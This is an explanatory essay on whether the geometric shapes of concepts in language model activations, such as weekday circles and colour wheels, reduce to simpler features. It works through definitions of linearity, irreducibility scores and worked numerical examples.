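# Whether the geometry of concepts in language models reduces to simpler features

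## What would it mean for a concept's shape to reduce to features?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and the lists for related concepts often form an orderly pattern. For example, the lists for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle, and a similar one for the months, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Other researchers have reported something like a colour wheel for hues and a helix for whole numbers.

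Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have not agreed on how to explain these shapes. One view is that the circle of weekdays is a basic unit of the model and has to be studied whole. Another is that the circle appears when several simpler properties, each of which the model represents separately, are plotted together. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "simpler" means, because at least three different operations could count as breaking a circle into simpler parts.

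### Activations, features and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer there is one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The next layer computes a token's new activation from its current one and those of earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that many of the studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", the token "Monday" has a new activation at every layer, and replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" changes all of them somewhat.

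A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that one can vary or read out, such as whether the token names a day or whether the text is in French. Engels and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the possible inputs, so "day of the week" can be one feature with two numbers. Most earlier work allowed only one number per feature.

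An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Reading along a direction means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction's vector and adding the products, which gives a single value. Writing along it means adding a multiple of the vector to the activation. The best vector for reading a feature may differ from the one that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose writing directions overlap. A reading direction for "cat" at right angles to the writing direction of "happy" still recovers "cat" without error, and vice versa.

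The linear representation hypothesis combines these ideas. It holds that every feature has one direction, along which a single number gives its strength, and that an activation is a sum of a few such features out of a very large stock:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each w is a direction, and each f is the strength of one feature, which is zero for most features on most inputs. At "Monday", the sum might contain one term each for English text, day names and Monday itself. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. They list the weekday circle among the counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is compatible with almost any finding, so they doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. *How to track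 your tangent space* (2026) states a more specific weak version, in which an activation is a sum of points from nearly perpendicular manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces of few dimensions, such as circles), only some of which are straight rays.

Language has far more than 4,096 properties worth representing. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, and some decoder can still recover each feature's value almost exactly. The overlap causes interference, so a reading for "Monday" also picks up a little of any feature that overlaps with it.

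Researchers mostly use two methods to find directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses those numbers as weights to rebuild the activation from a dictionary of directions. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many dictionary elements at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and needs no training. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Pictures of weekday circles usually show two of these components. In the SAE-based plots of Engels and colleagues, the circle mostly appeared in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the weekday features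 were active, which made the full shape closer to a cone.

Neither method shows whether the model uses the structure that the method finds. To test this, researchers use steering, in which they change an activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. For example, given the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they can replace the part of the activation that encodes Monday with the part that would encode Tuesday, and check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Thursday.

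### Seven weekdays on a circle

An idealised version of the weekday circle has radius 1 and places day k at the angle 2πk/7, where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Day k has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), so Monday lies at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97).

In a model, these two coordinates are amounts along two perpendicular directions, c and s, in activation space. If everything else in the activation is perpendicular to both, reading along c gives the cosine and reading along s gives the sine. Both readings are needed to tell Tuesday from Sunday, because the reading along c is 0.62 for both days, while the reading along s is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. Engels and colleagues fitted such a pair of readings to real activations by choosing the two directions whose readings came closest to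 these cosines and sines.

| Day | Angle | Reading along c | Reading along s | Score for "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.22 |

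The last column comes from a third direction in the same plane, which points from the centre to Tuesday. Each value is 0.62 times the first value plus 0.78 times the second. Tuesday scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62, and every other day scores below zero, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Tuesday alone. Each of the other six days has a direction that works the same way, so the plane holds seven overlapping directions, a small example of superposition. The seven points can be described as one circle with two coordinates or as seven directions, one for each day, and inspecting the points cannot show which of the two the model uses.

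### Three kinds of reduction

A reduction to coordinates treats the shape as a plot of a few numbers, each of which can be read linearly. For the weekdays, these numbers are the cosine and sine of each day's angle on a circle. The claim is weak by itself, because any seven points fit into six dimensions and so need at most six coordinates. It becomes informative when two coordinates are enough, when the readings still work on text that wasn't used to fit them, and when steering only those two coordinates changes the model's answers.

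Even then, the choice of cosine and sine is arbitrary. Starting the count on Thursday instead of Monday gives a different pair that recovers the days equally well. To show that one pair is special, a researcher would have to find a later part of the network that uses one of its numbers without the other. The two numbers also constrain each other, because a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the sine. This is roughly why Engels and colleagues can accept that the circle lies in an ordinary two-dimensional plane and still call it irreducible, meaning that it does not split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

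Reduction to attributes is a stronger claim. It says that the vector for Saturday is a sum of directions for properties that Saturday shares with other concepts, such as "day of the week", "weekend" and "near Sunday". Such properties can produce a circle. Suppose there are seven yes-or-no attributes, "within one day of Monday", "within one day of Tuesday" and so on, each with its own direction at right angles to the rest. Every day then has three attributes. Neighbouring days share two of them, days two apart share one, and days three apart share none. PCA on the seven vectors gives a perfect circle in calendar order, and its two components account for 84 per cent of the variance. This imaginary model stores no angle, and the circle results from the overlap between the days' attributes.

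The attributes in that calculation are artificial, since "within one day of Tuesday" applies to little except days. A convincing case needs attributes that also apply to other things. For example, one could estimate a "weekend" direction from words such as "brunch" or "holiday", without using any day names, and test whether it separates Saturday and Sunday from the other five days. One could also check that removing this direction moves the vectors for Saturday and Sunday but not the one for Tuesday. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this for images. It compares 36 vectors for coloured shapes in models that take both pictures and text. Two objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than two that shared neither, regardless of which colour or shape it was. This pattern would arise if each vector were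 the sum of a colour part and a shape part. However, the result concerns combinations of colour and shape, and does not show whether colour itself reduces to simpler features.

If a concept's shape reduces to separate states, it is a set of distinct points, and the researcher adds the curve through them. Activations for the seven weekdays occur in seven places, and a position halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday represents nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, call the opposing view, that points all along the curve stand for meaningful values, the continuous manifold assumption. They say it requires that activations occur in the gaps on ordinary inputs, and that these activations affect the model's behaviour as an intermediate value of the concept would. Their experiments on three models favour seven states, but they add that weekdays may be an especially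 easy case for that conclusion because no day falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

The three claims can hold or fail separately. The table above satisfies the first and third, since it describes seven isolated points by a cosine and a sine. A model that represented the position of a clock hand would satisfy the first and violate the third. Seven vectors at right angles would be seven separate states with no attributes in common, and they would not form a circle, so discreteness alone cannot account for calendar order. Attributes may be all-or-nothing, as in the calculation with seven of them, or they may come in degrees, with Friday evening counting as partly weekend. Confirming one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Neither perfect recovery of the day from two linear readings nor empty gaps between the days would show that Saturday contains a "weekend" part.

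Any test that looks only at activations can also miss the features a model uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the vectors are distributed, from features of the model, which are the variables the network's own computations use. Its example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE with four elements will learn one for each combination, because then only one element has to be active at a time. These elements describe the vectors well but miss the two variables the later layers use. Choosing between the two descriptions therefore requires looking at what later layers do.

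Later layers may also use the same vector in different ways. One part of the network could look up facts about Saturday in particular while another responds to anything that involves a weekend. Neither the list of days nor the list of attributes would then be the single right decomposition. The visible shape may also play no part in the model's calculations. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 with the features it uses for ordinary numbers, then converting 14 into February.

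### What a shape is made of and where it came from

A correct account of how a circle arose during training can leave open what the circle is made of. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in stretches of Wikipedia text. They built the network so that each word was a yes-or-no feature with one direction. The directions for the twelve months nevertheless formed a circle. PCA on the month entries of the raw records also gave a circle, with no network involved, because months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages. This circle therefore consists of twelve one-dimensional features and comes from the statistics of the text. The statistics may be much the same for a full language model, but nobody has built in its features, so we can't infer that a circle there consists of one-dimensional features, even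 if it has the same origin.

Even a complete list of features from an SAE, with an accurate description of when each is active, could also leave a concept's shape unexplained. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, another Apollo Research essay, points out that such a list would not explain why the days lie in order. Superposition explains overlap between directions as a result of crowding, which alone gives no reason for Monday to overlap more with Tuesday than with Thursday. A reduction that lists the features without explaining their arrangement therefore leaves out what made the circle interesting.

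### The view that the whole shape is the unit

Some researchers conclude that looking for simpler parts is the wrong approach. Engels and colleagues argue that the circular representations of days and months are the fundamental unit of computation in certain calendar problems. The interpretability company Goodfire makes the broadest case in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from May 2026. Its main demonstration uses a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers steered along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they steered in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled on the way or the car jumped elsewhere. The model therefore did not represent the car's position along a single straight direction, even though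 position is a single number.

The same post describes a curve in a language model along which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. The SAE features that rebuild this curve had labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "The word 'correlation'". Each label may fit its own stretch of the curve, but none mentions how words end. Goodfire says that the SAE "shatters" the manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise reports weekday features that each respond to one day. A follow-up post, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, compares single SAE directions to the proverbial blind men who each misjudge an elephant by touching one part of it. It grants that directions remain useful for decomposing activations, and uses groups of them to find the curves. Fel, Kowal and Byun,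 also at Goodfire, propose a block of several directions as the basic element instead of a single direction, because one number for "tree" can't capture whether the tree is a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine.

This view accepts that the shape reduces to coordinates, but objects that the coordinates mean nothing individually. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. But the cosine of a weekday is not a property that anyone would name, and it is useful only together with the sine. The objection seems fair for cosines but weaker for attributes, since "weekend" means something by itself. The example of the car in the valley doesn't apply to the calendar, because a car can be halfway up a hill, whereas the calendar's states are separate.

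In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic took a position between the two camps. Olah suggested that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, and each ray has a fixed meaning. But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays and none is privileged, so it is more natural to count the circle as one feature. On this approach, whether the circle is one feature or seven depends largely on what the points between the days represent. Olah proposed testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

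Even where single directions work very well, they may not be the most basic description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes recover the state of the board. They could derive those probes from a smaller set of parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that binds the two. The separate directions, though correct, were projections of a more structured representation.

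## Is a circular feature linear, and when can it not be split?

The statement that features are linear combines three claims that need not all be true: each feature varies along a single direction, a linear map can read the feature's value from the activation, and an activation is the sum of its features' contributions. Weekdays arranged in a circle on a plane contradict only the first claim.

Let f = (cos θ, sin θ) be a day's position on the circle, and let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions c and s. The activation at a weekday is then

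x = Vf + contributions of other features

Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" changes f but not the other terms, so the representation is still a sum. Reading along c and s returns f, so f is still linearly readable. A single direction is not enough, however, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along c. Other directions in the plane can give each day its own value, but never in calendar order.

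Lee and colleagues point out that whether a feature seems linearly readable also depends on how one defines the feature. If the target is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear formula on the ideal circle explains only 66 per cent of the variance. It predicts 2.0 for Monday instead of 0, and 0.75 for Tuesday instead of 1. If the targets are the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle, the fit is exact.

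*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses a different classification, with three kinds of linearity. Linear separability means that a linear classifier can tell a concept's values apart. Directional linearity means that changing a concept from one given value to another always moves the activation in the same direction, whatever values the other concepts have. Additive linearity means that the activation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each concept. The ideal weekday circle has all three properties. Going from Monday to Tuesday always adds (−0.38, 0.78), and going from Tuesday to Wednesday always adds (−0.85, 0.19). These steps differ, so adding one fixed vector can't move every day to the next. A matrix can do this by rotating each day's point by 51 degrees.

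A two-dimensional feature is compatible with linearity, because a plane is as much a linear object as a line. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues this by examining what an invertible linear map of the whole activation space preserves. Such a map takes lines to lines and planes to planes, but it can turn a circle into an ellipse, so it does not always preserve roundness.

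When many features share a space, a model could store them as a sum and still leave some of them unreadable by linear probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers m features, of which at most k are active at once. A number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for some decoder to recover every feature from the sum. If the decoder has to be linear, the number needed grows roughly with k².

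### From "not linear" to "not one-dimensionally linear"

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) first presented the weekday circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They took the linear representation hypothesis to mean that all representations are one-dimensional lines, and offered the circle as evidence against it. By the time the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, they had narrowed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They explain in a footnote that the earlier version had started a discussion about the difference between non-linear and multi-dimensional features. That discussion led them to state the hypothesis in two parts, one about lines and one about sparse sums, and they dispute only the part about lines.

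In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah wrote that Anthropic's earlier definition had conflated two ideas, one-dimensional features and features that behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed keeping the word "linear" for the mathematical behaviour, which means that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors (composition as addition) and that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction (intensity as scaling).

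A multi-dimensional feature can meet both conditions, but they restrict its shape. It can add to other features with little interference if its plane is almost perpendicular to theirs. Because distance from zero represents strength, a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. The weekday circle fits this description, since its angle represents the day and its radius represents the strength of the weekday features.

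Olah thought addition and scaling mattered much more than the number of dimensions. Most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights. Olah also considered adding approximate linear readability as a third condition, but wasn't sure how to formalise it. Two years later, Prieto and colleagues reported that there was still no consensus on the correct formulation.

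### A code that breaks the scaling rule

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a departure from linearity of the kind that would worry Olah. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the state has to hold the whole sequence. They tried states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest network repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error.

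They expected the network to store each position in its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then swapped the dimensions for chosen positions between two sequences and checked whether the network produced the recombined sequence. The swap always worked when the state had 1,024 numbers and never when it had 48 or 64. A variant that looked for pairs of adjacent tokens worked 97 per cent of the time with 256 numbers, but 1 per cent of the time with 48 or 64.

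The small networks turned out to store a token's position as a magnitude. Each token has much the same direction wherever it occurs, and earlier tokens have larger scales. Suppose the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state for the sequence "b d b" is then

b + 0.1d + 0.01b = 1.01b + 0.1d

Reading along b gives 1.01, which mixes the first and third tokens. To recover the tokens one at a time, the network outputs the dominant token, receives it back as the next input, removes it from the state, and then outputs whichever token now dominates. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the tokens are peeled off in layers.

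To check the account, they replaced one token with another by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled according to the position. With a state of 64 numbers, this worked 87 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent when they fixed the parameters that tie scale to position instead of learning them. Ordinary probes, including non-linear ones, failed to decode the whole sequence from the state at once. The code saves space because the network has to distinguish 30 directions at several scales instead of about 300 combinations of token and position.

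The state in this example is still a sum of vectors, so being a sum is too weak a test of linearity. Scaling a vector doesn't change the intensity of its feature here, because a shorter b means "b, but later" rather than "less b". No subspace holds only the third token. The weekday circle departs less from linearity, since two fixed readings recover the day completely.

The position-scaled edit also worked 94 per cent of the time in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for the onion code comes from the small networks, where the linear swaps failed. The code also suits only tasks that retrieve items in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers, the design behind current language models, learn it. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong version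 of the hypothesis. According to the post *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, even a long list of linear representations would be little evidence for that version.

### The definition of an irreducible feature

A two-dimensional plane may hold one feature or two, since any two unrelated features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues tell these cases apart by the distribution of a feature's values over the inputs on which it is active. One may rotate and shift the coordinates and then divide them into two groups, a and b:

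Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation or reflection and c is a shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes the distribution p separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise.

Separable means that the two groups are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Engels and colleagues give the example of a place name's latitude and longitude, which occur together all the time. But they treat the two numbers as independent, so they don't count them as one feature.

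A mixture combines two distributions that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. So only a varies on a share w of the inputs, and the feature takes values elsewhere on the rest. The paper's example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

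The definition leads to a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of irreducible features of a few dimensions each, x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, and the subspaces of different features are almost perpendicular. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such features can grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation. The exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension, which suggests that a model benefits from low-dimensional features. Their upper bound is much higher, though, so two-dimensional features could reduce the number that fit only slightly.

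Real activations are noisy and never satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a gives about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A value of zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

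M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. In two dimensions, this amounts to laying a narrow band across the cloud of points and finding the largest share of points that one band can cover. The tolerance ε sets the width of the band, and Engels and colleagues used 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's summary of this and related work, gives a simple example. Suppose a feature thought to be two-dimensional uses one direction on 60 per cent of inputs and a perpendicular direction on the other 40 per cent. A band along the more common direction covers 60 per cent of the points, so M is about 0.60.

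Engels and colleagues estimate S for a two-dimensional cloud of points by trying 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and calculate the mutual information from the number of points in each cell. To estimate M, they use 10,000 steps of gradient descent to search for the best band, whose edge starts soft and gradually hardens.

### Rings worked by hand

On a circle where every angle is equally likely, the cosine and the sine both average zero. The average of their product is half the average of sin 2θ, which is also zero, so the two are uncorrelated. They are still dependent, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. If they were independent, the average of cos²θ sin²θ would be ½ × ½ = ¼, but it is ⅛. Rotating the axes only shifts the angle's starting point, so the coordinates on any other pair of perpendicular axes are just as dependent, and the circle is not separable.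 PCA can't detect this dependence because it uses only correlations.

Now take the seven days of the week as equally likely points spaced evenly on the circle. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so a thin enough band covers at most two of the points and the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29. The index stays at 2/7 until the tolerance reaches about 0.17, when a band becomes wide enough to cover three neighbouring days. The seven points aren't separable either. In the table of weekdays, each day has a different sine, so the sine identifies the day and therefore the cosine. The sine and cosine share 1.95 bits of information, and no rotation lowers this.

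A circle of four equally likely points, however, can be split into two independent yes-or-no attributes. If spring, summer, autumn and winter sit in calendar order on a circle, 90 degrees apart, they form the corners of a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with its sides. One coordinate then separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other separates summer and autumn from winter and spring. The two coordinates are independent, so the separability index is zero.

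| Distribution | Mixture index M | Separability index S |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal continuous circle | 0.22 | no finite value without noise or a grid |
| Ideal ring of seven points | 0.29 | 1.95 bits |
| Ideal ring of four points | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Engels and colleagues' synthetic irreducible example | 0.18 | 2.68 bits |
| Engels and colleagues' synthetic reducible example | 0.64 | 0.37 bits |
| Weekday cluster in GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.95 bits |

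### How the calendar clusters scored

The weekday scores in the table come from Engels and colleagues' measurements on the plane where the GPT-2 circle is easiest to see. Both scores are worse than those of the ideal ring of seven. The varying radius is probably part of the reason, because a band through the centre contains weakly active points from every day. The mixture index would also rise if some days occurred more often than others.

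The argument that the circle is irreducible therefore rests on comparison. Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE directions from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and averaged each cluster's scores over up to four planes of principal components. When they ranked the clusters by (1 − M) × S, the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Under another way of combining the two scores, the weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th, so the months' rank depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula.

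The mixture index distinguishes the weekday cluster less clearly than the separability index does. *Notes on Geometry Papers* reads the scatter plot of all clusters as showing that most have a separability index below 0.2 bits and a mixture index above 0.4. On its best-looking plane, the weekday cluster has a separability index far above that usual range, but its mixture index of 0.48 is not obviously low. Engels and colleagues took a mixture index of 0.26 on one of their synthetic examples as a sign of a likely mixture. They accept that the relaxed scores measure a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

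Engels and colleagues picked out the three calendar clusters by eye, after looking at about half of the 1,000 clusters, and then found that they scored well. This supports using the scores to find candidates. It is weaker evidence that a high score identifies a real unit of the model, since several clusters ranked above the weekdays and Engels and colleagues could not say whether those were features they had failed to interpret.

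### Where the definition and the question part ways

The formal definition and the scores give different results for seven isolated points. Monday and Tuesday lie on a line and the other five days lie off it, so the points are formally a mixture, with w = 2/7. The same holds for any finite set of points in a plane. But M is low and S is high, which makes the ring look irreducible. The days in GPT-2 are close to this case. Engels and colleagues say that they cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, although phrases such as "very late on Monday" did shift the points in Mistral 7B. They add that continuity would lower the mixture index but is not a requirement. The drop would be small, from 0.29 for seven separate points to 0.22 for an ideal continuous circle. A ring can therefore score as irreducible and still reduce to separate states.

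The scores also depend on the choice of texts. If half of all mentions of a day in a collection of sports reports are of Saturday or Sunday, a band through those two points covers half the data. The mixture index then rises from 0.29 to at least 0.5, even though the model and the points are unchanged. In the ring of seasons, if summer occurs twice as often as each of the others, the two attributes are no longer quite independent, and the separability index rises from zero to 0.02 bits. That increase is small, but it means the exact condition for separability fails just because the texts mention summer more often.

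Another weakness is that the definition allows only rotations and shifts. Suppose two independent features are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Their sums fill a parallelogram, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. Axes along the two directions would separate the features, but the definition doesn't permit them because they aren't perpendicular. Overlapping directions are normal under superposition. Engels and colleagues expect different features to be almost perpendicular, in which case the error is small, but related features are the most likely to overlap strongly. Allowing any invertible linear change of coordinates, as in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, would remove the problem.

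Like any test based only on activations, the definition also ignores how the model uses them. A model that computes the distance between two cities needs latitude and longitude together, even if the two are statistically independent and therefore reducible under the definition. Conversely, a circle would still be irreducible under the definition if one part of the network used only its cosine and another part used only its sine.

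Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on how a model uses a feature. It starts with a set of prompts and a subspace whose contents can be swapped between any two of them, making the model give the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular parts that each pass this test, and if running the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. They preferred the statistical definition because this one needs a particular set of prompts, and they wanted to search a model without deciding in advance what to look for. Their evidence that models use the circles comes from separate interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which don't rely on the scores.

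### Features as spaces with distances

Separability and mixture also don't capture the calendar order of the circle's points, which is what made it striking. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, build this order into the feature by defining it as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. A feature that is only present or absent has one value. Years form an interval, with the number of years between them as the distance. Dates form a loop of 365 days, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way round. An activation is the sum of the contributions from the features that are present. Each contribution is a strength multiplied by a vector of length 1 that depends on the feature's value.

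The theory then needs two assumptions. The first is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so that a small change in the value makes a small change in the vector. The vectors therefore have the same topology as the values. An interval becomes a curve, seven separate values become seven separate points, and a loop becomes a loop, though not necessarily one that is round or lies in a plane.

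The other assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For values that are close together, it should depend only on the distance d between them and fall as d grows:

cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

From this Modell and colleagues derive their main result, which takes three steps. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). When d is small, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d² and the distance itself is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps along a path gives

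length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the space of values

The factor in front is the same everywhere, so it only sets the unit. Cosine similarity between near neighbours therefore encodes the feature's own distances, as long as we measure along the curve rather than straight across it. On a perfect circle, for example, two points separated by an angle d have cosine similarity cos d, which is about 1 − d²/2 for small d. So g′(0) is −½ and the factor is 1, which makes the length along the curve equal to the angle.

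Modell and colleagues also offer a reason why such curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. A simple arc is enough if the next layer only has to read a value z, but the curve has to extend into further dimensions if the layer also has to read z², z³ and so on, each by a linear map. When they plotted the weekday and month representations from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the loops moved up and down in a way that the usual flat plot doesn't show. Olah had warned in the note for Anthropic that what looks like noise outside the first principal components may be essential to the geometry. If so, scores that Engels and colleagues calculated on flat planes describe only projections of the feature.

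They tested the theory on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates they used vectors from text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, and for years they used activations from GPT-2. To measure distance along a curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links. Dates fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the curve and distance in the calendar.

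The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them didn't match because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation for distances rose to 0.99.

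The repair is plausible, since GPT-2 may well distinguish recent years more finely, but it came after the failure and used the same data. Any smooth curve will match an interval if the interval can be stretched freely, so the result is informative only to the extent that the stretching is simple and has a reason behind it. A prediction for a model with a different release date would be a better test. The measurements also need care. For the OpenAI vectors, the simple distances emerged only after Modell and colleagues projected the data onto the first few principal components, and the discarded components often showed structure too. A single false link between distant parts of a curve can also ruin the estimated distances, so researchers often have to prune the links by hand.

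The theory can't establish whether a shape is continuous, because the researcher chooses the space of values at the start. If the weekdays are seven separate values, no continuous path leads from Monday to Tuesday, so the result about path lengths doesn't apply. To apply it, the researcher must assume that the feature is time within the week, with the named days as seven points along it. Continuity is easier to justify for colour, because there are shades between red and orange. The difficulty with colour is choosing the right distance, and distance around the hue wheel fitted the colour vectors only weakly.

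## What is a language model's colour wheel made of?

The two coordinates of a hue might have an everyday meaning, unlike the cosine and sine of a weekday. Colour scientists describe a colour by how light it is, how red or green, and how yellow or blue. If a language model represented these properties separately, its colour wheel would reduce to coordinates that are also attributes. A model could also build colours from a few basic categories such as "red" and "green", from modifiers such as "dark", or from associations with objects such as blood and grass.

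### How two axes make a wheel

CIELAB is a standard colour space whose designers wanted equal distances to correspond to equal visible differences. It gives each colour three numbers, L, a and b. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a is positive for reddish colours and negative for greenish ones, and b is positive for yellowish colours and negative for bluish ones. For greys, a and b are both zero. A colour's hue is the angle of the point (a, b) around grey, and its strength, or chroma, is the distance from grey, √(a² + b²).

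Pure red on a computer screen has L, a and b values of about 53, 80 and 67. Its hue is the angle whose tangent is 67/80, which is 40 degrees. Pure blue has values of about 32, 79 and −108. Its b is negative, so it lies 54 degrees below the a axis, at a hue of 306 degrees.

| Screen colour | L | a | b | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 53 | 80 | 67 | 40° |
| Yellow | 97 | −22 | 94 | 103° |
| Green | 88 | −86 | 83 | 136° |
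| Blue | 32 | 79 | −108 | 306° |
| Dark red | 28 | 51 | 41 | 39° |
| Dark blue | 15 | 50 | −69 | 306° |

Red and blue have almost the same a, so only b distinguishes them, just as only the sine distinguished Tuesday from Sunday. Two numbers with ordinary names are therefore enough to make a wheel of hues.

The last two rows show that "dark" lowers the lightness and pulls the colour towards grey, but barely changes the hue. Going from red to dark red adds (−25, −29, −26), while going from blue to dark blue adds (−17, −29, 39). The step for "dark" in CIELAB therefore depends on the starting colour. Adding the red step to blue gives a colour about 65 units from dark blue, more than a third of the distance between red and blue.

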